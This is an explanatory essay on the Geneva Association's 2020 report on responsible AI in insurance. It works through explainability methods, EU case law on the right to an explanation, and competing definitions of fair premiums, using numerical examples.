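# The Geneva Association's 2020 report on responsible AI in insurance

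## The report, its authors and the principles it chose

*Promoting Responsible Artificial Intelligence in Insurance*, by Benno Keller, is a twenty-page report on how insurance companies should use artificial intelligence (AI). The Geneva Association, a research body whose members are the chief executives of insurers, published it in January 2020. By then, governments, companies and institutes had issued more than 80 sets of general principles for the ethical use of AI. Keller examines what two of the most common principles, transparency and fairness, mean for insurers in practice. The report ends with three recommendations, all for insurers.

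### How insurance works

Insurance rests on risk pooling, in which many policyholders share the cost of losses that none of them can foresee alone. Suppose 10,000 households each face a 1% chance a year of a fire that costs 20,000 francs. A single household will lose either nothing or 20,000 francs. An insurer that covers all of them can expect about 100 fires a year, and if the fires strike independently of one another, the number will fall between 80 and 120 in about 19 years out of 20. The average cost per household therefore stays near 200 francs, and it varies less in a larger pool. A premium of 200 francs plus something for expenses and bad years will cover the losses.

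Underwriting is deciding whether to insure someone, on what terms and at what price. Claims handling starts when a policyholder reports a loss. The insurer checks that the policy covers the loss and that it happened as described, and works out what it cost. Claims triage is the first step, in which staff or software sort incoming claims by type and complexity to decide how to handle each one.

Insurers face two old problems. Moral hazard means people take more risks because somebody else will pay. Adverse selection arises when customers know their own risk better than the insurer does. If half of the households above really have a 0.5% chance of fire and the other half 1.5%, their expected losses are 100 and 300 francs, so a uniform premium of 200 francs is a bad deal for the safer half. If those households leave, the insurer has to charge the rest 300.

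Insurers have long set prices with the generalised linear model, a statistical formula in which each fact about the customer has its own fixed effect. In car insurance the effects usually multiply. A base premium of 300 francs, times 1.4 for a young driver and 1.2 for a powerful car, gives 504, and anyone can see what each factor added. With machine learning, the software finds the patterns in past data itself. It may find that a powerful car matters a great deal for drivers of 20 and hardly at all for drivers of 50. An analyst can add that combination to a generalised linear model by hand, but has to think of it first. A machine learning system can find thousands of such combinations, which may improve the predictions but makes the price much harder to explain.

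The border between the two is not sharp. The UK Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation's *Snapshot Paper* (2019), an official study of AI in personal insurance, notes that some people count the generalised linear model as machine learning. According to Lindholm, Richman and colleagues in *Insurance Pricing* (2023), the main changes were cheaper data collection and storage, better methods for unstructured data and more computing power. They describe a surge of machine learning in non-life pricing over the preceding decade, along with growing worry about privacy and "black-box" prices.

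### Who made the report

The Geneva Association was founded in 1973 and describes itself on its *Who We Are* page as the think tank of the global insurance industry. It is a non-profit organisation in Zurich. Its members, at most 100 heads of insurance and reinsurance companies (which insure insurers), fund it. Its mission includes research and drawing attention to the good that insurance does.

Keller wrote the report as the association's special adviser on digital matters and innovation, a post held since May 2017. Keller was previously head of research and public policy development at Zurich Insurance Group, according to the Geneva Association's biography *Benno Keller*. In *Big data, insurance and the expulsion from the Garden of Eden*, written at Zurich Insurance, Keller and Hott (2015) had already discussed the consequences of banning the use of risk information in underwriting.

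Thomas Buberl, chief executive of the French insurer AXA, sponsored the research programme on new technologies and data that includes the report. Twelve people from AIG, Allianz, Aviva, AXA, Dai-ichi Life, Generali, Intact Financial, Nippon Life and Swiss Re formed a working group that supported the research. Six more specialists, from Allianz, AXA, Generali, Intact and the Chinese group Ping An, attended a workshop on the topic. According to the Geneva Association's *Annual Report 2019* (2020), the heads of all nine working-group companies except Dai-ichi Life sat on the association's board in May 2020. The only person from outside the industry in the acknowledgements is Michele Loi of the University of Zurich, whom Keller thanks for "insights and inputs". Keller names no regulator or consumer organisation there.

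This is an industry document, so its accounts of what insurers do call for the same caution as any company's account of itself. Keller writes that one unnamed insurer's new pricing algorithms "considerably increase predictive accuracy" and that AI tools for sales agents have proved very effective, but gives no figure for either. Readers can more easily check the arguments about explanation and fairness, which rest largely on published computer science and ethics, although some of that work also came from AXA's own researchers. Some of these arguments are inconvenient for insurers. Keller concedes, for example, that the benefits of a very complex model may not justify the loss of clarity. Industry authorship probably affected the choice of questions more than the honesty of the discussion.

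### Uses, benefits and warnings

Keller describes AI as it was in 2019. Chatbots answered customers' questions about health and car policies around the clock, guided them through claims and sometimes completed the transaction. Computer vision software, which extracts information from images, checked photographs of cars against applicants' written descriptions. It also read accident forms so that claims could go to the right team. One health insurer's system identified the treatment, diagnosis and amount from a policyholder's photograph of a medical bill and matched them with the person's cover within seconds. Another insurer used satellite images to measure fields of wheat, corn and rice for crop insurance.

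Other systems advised people who then made the decision. Some suggested further products a customer might buy, and sales agents chose whether to call. One car insurer used machine learning to predict claims and set premiums, with the same data as before (type and make of car, age and claims history). Few insurers let a system decide alone, though Keller cites a forecast by the consultancy McKinsey that manual underwriting would no longer exist by 2030 for most personal and small-business products.

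The *Snapshot Paper*, an outside view published four months earlier, called the industry's adoption of AI "nascent" and quoted a 2018 survey by the consultancy Capgemini in which only 2% of insurers worldwide had put AI into full-scale use. The Geneva Association's chairman wrote in its *Annual Report 2025* (2026) that AI was becoming more deeply embedded across underwriting, claims, distribution and risk modelling.

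Keller sees three possible benefits for society but does not estimate their size. Better knowledge of risk could widen pooling by letting insurers offer life cover to people with existing illnesses, or cover dangers they had found hard to price, such as cyberattacks. Pooling could also become cheaper through automation, sharper risk assessment, and less moral hazard and adverse selection. Finally, AI could help prevent losses through early warnings and premiums that reward people for lowering their risk.

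The wider pool is in tension with a warning that follows almost at once, that personalised insurance could exclude groups whom insurers consider high risk. Both effects come from pricing risks separately. In the fire example, a model that can tell the two kinds of household apart cures adverse selection, because the safer half now pays 100 francs and has no reason to leave, but the other half pays 300. The pool grows only if the lower price brings in more people than the higher price drives out, and Keller has no evidence on that. The *Snapshot Paper* had none either, and considered it too early to judge the distributional effects. It thought outright refusals unlikely and was more concerned that some people would be unable to afford cover. It warned that if this happened to enough people, the customer base could shrink until pooling became impractical.

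Keller's other main warning is about scale. Human underwriters make mistakes and have prejudices, but there are many of them and their errors differ. When an insurer hands a decision to one model, any systematic error in that model affects every customer it assesses, so even a small error can do widespread harm.

### From 84 guidelines to two principles

The report relies on a survey by three researchers at ETH Zurich for its list of principles. Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence*, examined whether the many published guidelines for ethical AI agreed. They looked through existing collections of links, ran web searches for phrases such as "AI principles", and followed up citations. They kept documents in five European languages and excluded academic papers and laws. Two researchers then labelled each passage by hand with the ethical idea it expressed.

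The survey covered 84 documents in the end, 88% of them from after 2016. Private companies had issued 19 and government agencies 18. The United States and the United Kingdom together accounted for more than a third, and no African or South American country had a document of its own. Keller gives regional shares of about a third each for the United States and the European Union and a fifth each for Britain and Asia, which add up to more than 100%. The survey's own counts put the United States and the European Union at under a quarter each. The survey identified eleven principles, five of which appeared in more than half of the documents.

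| Principle in the survey | Documents, of 84 | Name in Keller's report | Treatment there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency | 73 | Transparency and explainability | A section of its own |
| Justice and fairness | 68 | Fairness | A section of its own |
| Non-maleficence | 60 | Safety | Brief remarks |
| Responsibility | 60 | Accountability | Part of the advice on governance |
| Privacy | 47 | Privacy | Brief remarks and a glossary entry |

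These are counts of mentions, and they show less agreement than the phrase "core principles" suggests. No principle appeared in all 84 documents, and Jobin and colleagues found, as Keller reports, that issuers differed widely over what each one meant, why it mattered and how to put it into practice. The cut-off at half also affects which principles count as core, since beneficence, the duty to do good, narrowly missed it with 41 documents. Solidarity, under which lower-risk policyholders help pay for higher-risk ones, appeared in only six, yet insurance cannot do without it. Keller later treats it as one of the meanings of fairness.

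The survey supplied the list. For detail on what the principles require, Keller compared eight guidelines:

- *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, by an expert group that the European Commission set up
- *Everyday Ethics for Artificial Intelligence*, by IBM
- *Ethically Aligned Design*, by the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE)
- *Responsible Machine Learning Principles*, by the Institute for Ethical ML
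- *AI Principles*, by Microsoft
- the Recommendation on Artificial Intelligence of the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries
- the principles of the Monetary Authority of Singapore for AI and data analytics in that country's financial sector
- *How to Prevent Discriminatory Outcomes in Machine Learning*, by the World Economic Forum

Keller gives no reason for choosing these eight. Five of them are also in the survey; the OECD adopted its text in May 2019, a month after the survey's search ended. Only the Singapore principles address finance, and none of the eight is about insurance alone. They are also very different kinds of document, with Microsoft's principles running to 51 words and the IEEE's to more than 260 pages. Keller's most useful finding from the comparison is that the issuers, apart from the European expert group, generally do not acknowledge that their principles can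 conflict. An insurer that wants a model to be both accurate and explicable faces that conflict immediately.

Keller selects two of the five principles, transparency and fairness, for close study. In the summary, Keller writes that they raise "particularly complex issues in insurance", but in the main text makes the stronger claim that the issues are specific to insurance. The stronger claim fits fairness, because insurers charge people different prices for different risks, so a simple demand to treat everyone alike does little to determine what is fair. It fits transparency less well, because a bank must explain a refusal just as an insurer must, and one of Keller's own sample explanations concerns a loan.

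Keller stresses that the other three principles matter just as much, and notes that insurers are already subject to laws on data protection, discrimination and conduct. He returns to accountability in the recommendations, advising each company to decide who is responsible for its AI. Safety receives less attention. The chapter on benefits mentions Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that quickly began producing racist messages, and Google Flu, a system that fitted its past data too closely and then failed to predict influenza outbreaks. The closest thing to advice on detecting such failures is an example given under fairness, in which an unnamed insurer runs nine tests on the output of its pricing models. "Safety" is also narrower than the survey's term, "non-maleficence", which included security, precaution and harm in general.

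Privacy is the hardest omission to defend on the ground that Keller gives. The *Snapshot Paper* had already described privacy problems that arise from the way insurers work. A life insurer used to ask customers whether they exercised. Now it might observe their exercise through a fitness tracker or infer it from supermarket purchases, and some insurers took an interest in how people moved the mouse while filling in a form. Aviva had a scheme to ask customers fewer questions by using third-party data. That saves time, but it can lead customers to think the company knows little about them, and people do not correct records they have never heard of. The *Snapshot Paper* also fairly states the insurers' answer, that more data brings premiums closer to the actual risk and helps to expose fraud. Keller set out to examine trade-offs of this kind, and this one bears directly on fairness because the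 data an insurer may collect limit the prices it can set. Keller partly concedes this in a footnote, where safety and privacy "may be seen as a foundation for the fair use of AI". The same footnote contains a more practical explanation for the omission, since it refers readers to a report on big data and privacy that Keller wrote for the association in 2018.

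## Explaining an AI decision to an insurance customer

Ex ante disclosure means telling customers before a decision that they are talking to a chatbot, or that AI will help set their premium. Ex post explanation means telling them afterwards why a decision was made, such as why their premium went up. All eight guidelines that Keller compared call for some form of disclosure, but they differ more on explanation. The Singapore principles, for example, call for firms to explain a decision on request, while the OECD and the World Economic Forum want firms to explain the logic behind it.

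Explaining a decision is harder than disclosure because the explanation has to be simple enough to use, and Keller accepts that a complex account of an algorithm means little to most people. Keller borrows three aims for a useful explanation from *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017). An explanation should help people understand why a decision was made, give them grounds to contest it, and show them what to change to get a better result next time.

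An explanation can serve one of these aims without serving the others. A customer whose premium rose because of age may fully understand the reason but be unable to change it. Someone whose record wrongly includes another driver's accident needs grounds to contest the price, and advice on safer driving won't help.

Keller lists five options for explaining a decision after it is made and links the choice among them to how much the decision affects the customer. Keller does not assess the options against the three aims, so the last column below adds that assessment.

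| Option | Keller's example | Aims it serves |
|---|---|---|
| General logic | The car premium depends on age, type of car and a risk score for speed, acceleration and braking | Understanding, in general terms |
| Logic of the individual decision | The premium rose because the customer's risk score rose | Understanding, and contesting if the score is wrong |
| Counterfactual explanation | The insurer would have covered the home if the owner had installed storm shutters | Knowing what to change, and contesting if the shutters were already there |
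| Certification | An independent body has certified the rating model as accurate and fair | None directly |
| Published audit | Anyone can read the full report of an independent audit | Contesting, if the audit found a relevant fault |

Keller offers these as substitutes for cases where nobody can explain what each variable did in an individual decision. The second option is an odd one to include because it requires that explanation. Certificates and audits do not, but with them customers have to trust someone else's judgement of the whole model and learn nothing about their own case.

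A decision based on a simple formula is easy to explain. Suppose a car insurer sets the annual premium at 400 francs plus 5 francs for each point of a driving score, with riskier driving scoring higher. A customer with a score of 60 pays 400 + 5 × 60 = 700 francs. With a score of 40, the same customer would have paid 600. That comparison serves all three aims, because the customer can see where the price came from, dispute the 60 if it is wrong, and work out that lowering the score by one point saves 5 francs. A machine learning model usually has no such formula to read.

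### Three ways to explain a complex model

One approach is to build a surrogate, a simple model that imitates the complex one. The analyst runs data on many real or invented customers through the complex model, records the prices, and trains a simple model, such as a linear model or a small decision tree, to reproduce them. The analyst then uses the simple model to explain the decision. A global surrogate imitates the complex model for all customers, while a local surrogate imitates it only for customers similar to the person who asked.

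The weakness of a surrogate model is that the customer gets an explanation of the surrogate rather than the real model. Suppose the real model charges 500 francs for every score up to 50 and 700 francs for every score above that. A straight line fitted to those prices, for scores from 0 to 100, rises by about 3 francs a point. Based on the line, a customer with a score of 90 would expect to save about 30 francs by lowering it to 80, but would save nothing. A customer at 51 would save 200 francs by lowering the score one point, but the line shows a saving of only about 3 francs. A local surrogate is more accurate at 90, but near 50 its results depend on how wide a range of nearby scores the analyst chose.

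Keller grants that the technique "needs to be better understood". Laub, Pho and Wong (2025), in *An Interpretable Deep Learning Model for General Insurance Pricing*, point out that a developer can train a model so that after-the-fact techniques fail to capture its real logic. An insurer could then show a regulator a reassuring but misleading surrogate. Shapley values, another popular technique, divide a prediction among the inputs that produced it. According to Krúpová, Rachdi and Guibert (2025), in *Explainable Boosting Machine for Predicting Claim Severity and Frequency in Car Insurance*, the usual version of this division is exact when a model adds up a separate effect for each input. When inputs interact, as they do in most black boxes, it does not isolate the effect of any one input, and the more exact versions soon take too much computing.

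Monotonic constraints change the model itself. The developer requires the price to move in only one direction as a given input rises, so that a higher driving score, for instance, can never lower the premium. One way to do this is to build the rule into the structure of the model. Another is to add a penalty during training, so that the software minimises

average prediction error + ω × size of the breaches

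where ω sets how much accuracy the developer will give up for the rule. Keller's argument for such constraints is that people easily grasp relationships that run one way, and that generalised linear models usually produce them.

A monotonicity constraint makes prices less accurate where the true relationship changes direction. If drivers of 20 and drivers of 80 both have more accidents than drivers of 50, a price that can only fall with age will be too low for the oldest, and a price that can only rise will be too low for the youngest. The constraint also explains less than it seems to, because a customer learns that a lower score will not raise the premium but not whether a 20-point difference changes it by 100 francs or by 1 franc.

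A counterfactual explanation avoids describing the model at all. It states what would have had to differ for the decision to differ. Wachter and colleagues leave the model as it is and search among imaginary customers for one who gets the desired result and otherwise resembles the real customer as closely as possible. For each candidate x′ the computer works out

λ × (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

Here f(x′) is the model's output for the candidate, y′ is the desired output, and d is the distance between the candidate and the real customer x. The first part grows as the candidate's output gets further from the desired output, and the second grows as the candidate becomes less like the customer. The computer finds the candidate with the lowest total, raises λ to give the first part more weight, and repeats until the output is close enough to y′.

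In the simple driving example, the customer starts with a score of 60 and the target premium is 600 francs. If 10 points of score count as one unit of distance, a λ of 0.001 gives a score of 42 and a premium of 610 francs. Raising λ to 0.01 gives a score of 40.2 and a premium of 601 francs. As λ increases further, the score approaches 40.

The suggested changes depend heavily on how the analyst measures distance. Wachter and colleagues tried the method on a small neural network that predicted law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grades and entrance test. A crude measure produced impossible earlier grade averages, including −1.6 and 8.4. They got sensible values by dividing each change by how much that variable typically varies among students, and by using a measure that favours changes to few variables. For the two black students among the five examples, the counterfactual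 still changed their race as well as their test score. Students can't change their race, so this is useless as advice, but it gives them fairly good grounds for a complaint.

### When the advice misleads

A counterfactual explanation can describe the model accurately and still be bad advice. Wachter and colleagues concede that their method treats variables as independent, which they seldom are in practice. For example, a customer who improves a driving score by moving from a city to a quiet village also changes address, which may itself affect the premium.

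A less obvious problem is that a model gives a price even for kinds of customers missing from its training data. Suppose an insurer has no customers with powerful cars and scores near 40, and its model happens to price that combination at 600 francs although every similar combination costs 700. The insurer advises a customer with a powerful car and a score of 60 to aim for 40. By the time the customer's score reaches 40, the insurer has retrained the model on newer data, and the premium is still 700.

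Keller warns that counterfactuals may be unreliable, citing *Issues with post-hoc counterfactual explanations* by Laugel, Lesot and colleagues (2019). The researchers propose three properties to look for. Proximity means that the suggested case is close to a real case with the desired outcome. Connectedness means that a chain of small steps links the suggestion to a real case without the model's answer changing along the way. Stability means that similar people get similar explanations, though the researchers admit that they cannot yet define it properly, since a method that gave everyone the same wrong explanation would be perfectly stable. In a toy test on measurements of iris flowers, 17.8% of the counterfactuals lacked connectedness. The researchers deliberately chose a setting that produced such failures, so the figure shows only that they can happen.

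*The Dangers of Post-hoc Interpretability*, a companion paper by Laugel, Lesot and colleagues (2019), has better evidence on how common unconnected counterfactuals are. It reports five tests on four sets of data, including Boston house prices and records of reoffending in the United States. Depending on the test, 29% to 81% of the cases had at least one unconnected counterfactual nearby. The highest figure, for reoffending, overstates the problem because a method may not choose an unconnected counterfactual that exists nearby. When the researchers tried three existing methods on the riskier cases, 94% to 98% of the suggestions for the reoffending data were connected. The lowest share in any of the tests was 63%, for the data on flowers. Logistic regression, a generalised linear model for yes-or-no outcomes, has no unconnected counterfactuals by design.

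None of these tests used insurance data. They all involved sorting cases into classes, so they bear more directly on a refusal of cover than on a premium. AXA's research fund paid for the work, and Marcin Detyniecki of AXA, who co-wrote it, attended the workshop for Keller's report, so an insurer had early notice of the problem. Keller advises monitoring the quality of counterfactuals but doesn't say how. Proximity and connectedness are obvious measures to check. Both require the training data, which an insurer normally has but outsiders often lack.

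### Whether a clear model costs accuracy

Insurers would have less need for these techniques if they could use models that people can read directly. Keller objects that such models may be less accurate, though the wording varies. In the summary, more interpretability "often" means reduced benefits, while in the main text it "may" reduce accuracy.

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin challenged this assumption in 2019. According to Laub and colleagues, she argued that explanations of a black-box model are approximations that can mislead, so people should prefer readable models when the stakes are high. With well-prepared data and meaningful variables, these models can be about as accurate as black boxes. Users can also see and correct the models' mistakes, which may improve accuracy further.

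Wachter and colleagues, however, had argued two years earlier that a duty to explain a model's internal logic to lay people could rule out many standard methods, and that the explanations might be of little use to them. Krúpová and colleagues favour readable models, but cite several studies in which more flexible methods predicted insurance claims better than generalised linear models. Researchers have measured the size of this difference on car insurance claims.

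Many of them use the same French motor liability data. The cleaned version in *Semantic insurance pricing with large language models* (2026) has 676,782 policies and 35,976 claims. The usual score is the Poisson deviance, which measures how badly predicted claim counts fit the actual ones, so lower is better. If a model predicts 0.05 claims for a policy, the score is 0.1 when there is no claim and about 4.1 when there is one. Since accidents are largely due to chance, even an excellent model scores well above zero, and the differences between models look small.

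In *Tab-TRM* (2026), a traditional generalised linear model with 50 parameters scored 24.102 on policies held back from training, in units of one hundredth. Lower scores are better. A new neural network scored 23.630, and the average of several such networks scored 23.589, about 2% lower than the linear model. According to *Semantic insurance pricing with large language models*, even a cut of about 1% may be financially substantial across a large portfolio.

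The traditional model is no longer the only readable one. Laub and colleagues built a model that gives each variable, and each chosen pair of variables, its own small neural network and adds up the results. An actuary can plot each part as a curve or surface and see exactly what it contributes to the price. The training also keeps the number of parts small, smooths the curves and can make them monotonic. The model predicted better than the other methods in most comparisons, on both synthetic and real insurance data. The researchers were testing their own model, so some caution is warranted.

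Krúpová and colleagues tested a similar idea, the explainable boosting machine, on French claims for accidental damage to cars from 2012 to 2021. The software takes one variable at a time, fits a small decision tree to the remaining errors and makes a slight correction, cycling through the variables many times. This produces step-shaped curves that anyone can inspect. None of the claim-frequency models tested, which included the black-box method XGBoost, was clearly the most accurate. The researchers also used the curves to choose better groupings for an ordinary generalised linear model, which then performed nearly as well as the boosting machine without interactions. The traditional model may therefore be at a disadvantage partly because nobody has found the right groupings, and machine learning can find them without setting the price itself.

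Readable models have limits too. Krúpová and colleagues note that once a model includes pairs of variables, an analyst can divide the effect between a pair and its members in more than one way, so the apparent effect of age may change when the analyst adds age combined with car type. A curve for each variable is also little help with photographs, because a single pixel means nothing on its own. For ordinary motor pricing, though, Keller's trade-off looks weak. An insurer may well gain accuracy by moving from a standard generalised linear model to a neural network, but it could probably get much, perhaps all, of that gain from a newer readable model.

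### What EU law requires

Keller says in a footnote that the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, accepts that explaining a model's output may not always be possible, and that other measures such as traceability and audits may then be required. This passage actually comes from the *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* by the European Commission's expert group, one of the eight guidelines in the comparison. The web page *Explicability* reproduces it almost word for word. The error was probably a slip, since Keller's main text credits the same measures to the expert group. But the guidelines are voluntary, unlike the GDPR, so a reader could wrongly conclude that the law excuses insurers whose models are too complex to explain.

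The footnote just before it is correct that the GDPR requires firms to give people "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. For years lawyers disagreed about whether this amounted to a right to an explanation. Wachter and colleagues thought it did not, because the word "explanation" appears only in the law's preamble, which is not binding.

The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) decided otherwise in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet rated the customer a bad risk. The agency would say little except that it had given certain social and demographic data equal weight. The information it sent even suggested that the customer's credit was very good. An expert for the Austrian court thought the customer should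 receive the mathematical formula, the value for each factor and a list of other scores for comparison.

The CJEU held that people in this position have "a genuine right to an explanation", because they cannot properly contest a decision they do not understand. The firm must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, however complex, so that the person can tell which personal data it used and how. A complex formula or a detailed list of every step is not enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. The CJEU added that, for profiling of this kind, a national court could accept information on how far different personal data would have changed the result.

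That last point comes close to endorsing counterfactuals, which *Artificial Intelligence Governance Principles* (2021), a report by an expert group of the European insurance supervisor, had also recommended for premiums. In the driving example, an insurer could name the data behind the score and add that a score of 40 would have meant a premium of 600 francs. The judges did not discuss surrogates, but a surrogate that misdescribes the model would hardly convey the principles "actually applied". Certificates and audits look insufficient on their own, because they do not show customers which of their data affected the decision. But the ruling does not require a counterfactual to pass the tests of Laugel and colleagues, so an explanation that satisfies a court might still be poor advice.

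Insurers also cannot use trade secrets as a general reason to refuse an explanation. An insurer that believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the interests on both sides. The CJEU rejected an Austrian rule that denied access by default when a trade secret was at stake.

The right covers only decisions that are fully automated and have legal or similarly significant effects. That excludes many of the systems Keller describes, in which a person makes the final decision. But according to a commentary on Mondaq, the CJEU had already ruled in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA that a score can itself count as an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to deal with someone. An insurer that buys in risk scores and nearly always follows them could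 be in the same position, even if a person makes the final decision. A higher premium is less clearly a significant effect than an outright refusal. Keller cites EU guidance under which a personalised price could qualify if the customer can no longer afford it, but a difference of 100 francs would not usually make insurance unaffordable.

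## What counts as a fair premium

Keller discusses three ideas of a fair premium. Actuarial fairness means customers with similar risks pay similar premiums, each matching the customer's expected loss. Non-discrimination means premiums do not depend on protected traits such as sex or ethnicity, though people disagree about the exact definition. Solidarity means lower-risk customers help pay for higher-risk customers so that cover stays affordable.

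Suppose an insurer covers two groups of equal size. Members of group A have an expected loss of 100 francs a year, and members of group B 200. Ignoring expenses, the actuarially fair premiums are 100 and 200. Solidarity favours a single premium of 150, and so does non-discrimination if the law protects group membership. But A's members then pay 50 francs more than their expected loss. If half of them leave as a result (adverse selection), the premium has to rise to about 167 to cover the expected losses of those who remain.

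Keller concludes that perfect non-discrimination is impossible in insurance. Selecting and pricing risks means treating people differently because of facts about them, so insurers "must choose how to discriminate". This is too strong logically, because a single premium for everybody depends on no protected trait. Some markets come close to this, such as private health insurance in Ireland, where people on the same plan pay the same whatever their health (Boonen, Fan and Quan, 2026, *Fairness-Aware Insurance Pricing*). Boonen, Fan and Quan add that fairness across that market depends on a working scheme to even out risks between insurers. Keller's claim holds for an insurer whose competitors can offer safer customers a lower price.

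### Traits that predict risk

Keller's definition of non-discrimination rules out premiums based on "irrelevant factors that the individual cannot influence", especially factors that relate to protected groups. In a four-page research brief on the report, Keller repeats the definition without the word "irrelevant" and does not explain the change.

The missing word determines whether an insurer can base prices on a trait that predicts losses but that nobody can change. If B's losses really are higher, group membership is relevant, so the insurer may charge B 200 francs under the report's definition but not under the brief's. The report's definition also makes non-discrimination nearly redundant, because an actuarially fair premium already excludes irrelevant factors. The conflict Keller describes between actuarial fairness and non-discrimination arises only under the brief's definition.

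Insurers, customers and lawmakers have disputed the use of such traits since the nineteenth century. In 1884 Massachusetts banned insurers from charging black and white customers different life insurance premiums, according to *The Fairness of Machine Learning in Insurance* (Barry and Charpentier, 2022). Twelve years later Frederick Hoffman, with the support of the insurer Prudential, published a book on the higher mortality of black Americans. He argued that equal premiums would be statistically unfair, and that insurers could therefore obey the law only by refusing black customers altogether. He attributed the higher mortality to race itself rather than to social and environmental causes.

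Barry and Charpentier distinguish three kinds of objection to a rating factor. The first is that the factor reflects prejudice and does not predict losses. The second is that it predicts losses but does not cause them. In American lawsuits of the 1980s, for example, plaintiffs argued that women cost car insurers less because they drove fewer miles, so insurers should use mileage instead of sex. Third, people may object to using a factor even when they accept that it causes losses, as with genetic data in health insurance. The word "irrelevant" clearly applies only to the first kind of factor.

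The European Union's rule against pricing insurance by sex follows the reasoning in Keller's brief. A 2004 directive on equal treatment had let member states exempt insurers whose statistics justified different prices for men and women, but the CJEU struck down that exemption in 2011. An opinion in the case described sex as a characteristic "over which he or she has no influence". Keller notes that insurers in some other countries, including the United States, may still price by sex.

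Whether people can influence a risk factor does not always settle whether using it is fair, though. Barry and Charpentier point out that some people choose to live where floods are likely, while others cannot afford to live anywhere else. Lawmakers may also object to factors that people do choose. In September 2026, California's insurance commissioner, Ricardo Lara, proposed to stop car insurers from using marital status to set rates, according to Insurance Journal's *California Insurance Commissioner Proposes End to Marital Status Use in Auto Rates* (2026).

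### How a banned trait returns through a proxy

Keller lists several ways bias can enter a model. The insurer may have collected its data in a biased way, people may have labelled the examples according to their own prejudices, or the customers may differ greatly from those in the training data. Accurate records can also mislead. Barry and Charpentier retell a case in which a model rated pneumonia patients with asthma as low-risk because more of them survived. They survived more often because hospitals knew they were in great danger and treated them faster.

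Proxies remain a problem even when the data is unbiased. These are permitted variables that correlate with a protected trait and can stand in for it. After American law barred race as a factor, insurers and banks drew up maps of mainly black districts and refused to serve them, a practice known as redlining. Barry and Charpentier also cite a 2017 analysis that found car liability premiums were 10% higher on average in postal areas associated with minorities. Machine learning can produce such a result without anyone intending it, because the software picks out whatever combination of variables predicts losses.

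Suppose the insurer in the example deletes the group label and prices by district instead. 80% of A's members live in the country and 20% in the city, and the shares are reversed for B. The district itself has no effect on losses. The average loss is 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 200 = 120 francs in the country and 180 in the city, so these become the premiums. A's members now pay 0.8 × 120 + 0.2 × 180 = 132 francs on average, and B's members pay 168. The gap between the groups falls from 100 francs to 36.

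The price has also become less accurate for individuals. An A member in the city pays 180 francs but has an expected loss of 100, while a B member in the country pays 120 but has an expected loss of 200. Using more variables brings back more of the gap between the groups' average premiums. If the insurer found a combination that separated the groups with 95% accuracy instead of 80%, the premiums would be 105 and 195, and 81 francs of the original 100-franc gap would remain.

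### Taking the proxy out of the price

An insurer can remove the proxy's effect by using the protected trait in the calculation but not in the final price. The discrimination-free price is

h*(x) = Σ μ(x, d) P*(d)

Here x is the customer's permitted details, such as the district, and d is the protected group. The expected loss for someone with those details in that group is μ(x, d), and P*(d) is the group's weight, which is the same for every customer. The sum runs over all the groups. Boonen and colleagues trace the method to a 2011 paper by Pope and Sydnor, and credit a 2022 paper by Lindholm and others with suggesting each group's share of all customers as its weight.

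In the example, a city customer's expected loss is 100 francs in group A and 200 in group B. Weighting the groups equally gives a price of 150, and the same calculation gives 150 for a country customer. The ordinary district price differs because it weights the groups by their share of each district's residents, which makes the address a proxy for group.

The formula does not guarantee that both groups pay the same on average. If city driving added 40 francs to losses in both groups, the prices would be 150 francs in the country and 190 in the city. A's members would pay 158 francs on average and B's 182, because more of B's members live in the city. Some people would accept that gap as the real cost of city driving, but others would ask why more of B's members live there.

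It also does not guarantee that premiums cover losses. Suppose city life added 100 francs to the losses of B's members only. The prices would then be 150 and 200 francs, so the insurer would collect an average of 175 francs per customer, while losses would average 190. The insurer could raise all premiums to cover the shortfall, but an insurer that sold only in the city would still lose money. Even in the original example, a city customer costs 180 francs on average and pays 150.

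The calculation also requires data on the protected trait. Boonen and colleagues note that many European insurers stopped recording customers' sex after the EU ban, and an insurer without that information cannot easily find out whether its other variables act as proxies for it. Barry and Charpentier cite researchers who would let firms collect data on protected traits to check their models.

### What cannot hold at once

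Keller writes that no one can satisfy all mathematical definitions of fairness at once, citing a theorem from Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan's *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*. The best-known case behind this debate is COMPAS, a program that American courts used to predict reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica found that COMPAS wrongly rated black defendants as high-risk nearly twice as often as white ones, as Baumann (2025) recounts in *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning*. Yet its overall accuracy was the same for both groups, according to Barry and Charpentier.

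The theorem concerns three particular conditions for a score that estimates the chance of a yes-or-no outcome:

- In each group, the score matches the real frequency, so that 20% of the people with a score of 20% have the outcome.
- Among people who turn out not to have the outcome, the average score is the same in both groups.
- Among people who do have it, the average score is also the same in both groups.

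No score can meet all three conditions unless the outcome is equally common in both groups or the score predicts every case perfectly. Suppose 10% of A's members and 20% of B's have a claim. Let u be the average score of people without a claim and v that of people with one. If the score matches real frequencies, each group's average score equals its claim rate, which gives

0.9u + 0.1v = 0.1 for A

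0.8u + 0.2v = 0.2 for B

The only solution is u = 0 and v = 1, which no insurer can achieve, because it would have to give a score of 0% to everyone without a claim and 100% to everyone with one.

The theorem applies directly when an insurer estimates the chance of a claim or of fraud, but it does not strictly carry over to premiums, which estimate an amount of money. Suppose minor risks lose either 0 or 200 francs with equal chances, and major risks either 900 or 1,100. Premiums of 100 and 1,000 francs then match expected losses in both groups, and any two people with the same loss have paid the same premium. This is true even if B has far more major risks than A, and even though nobody can predict a single loss. With real risks, the losses overlap. Most drivers, careful or not, have no claim in a given year, so the conflict usually returns.

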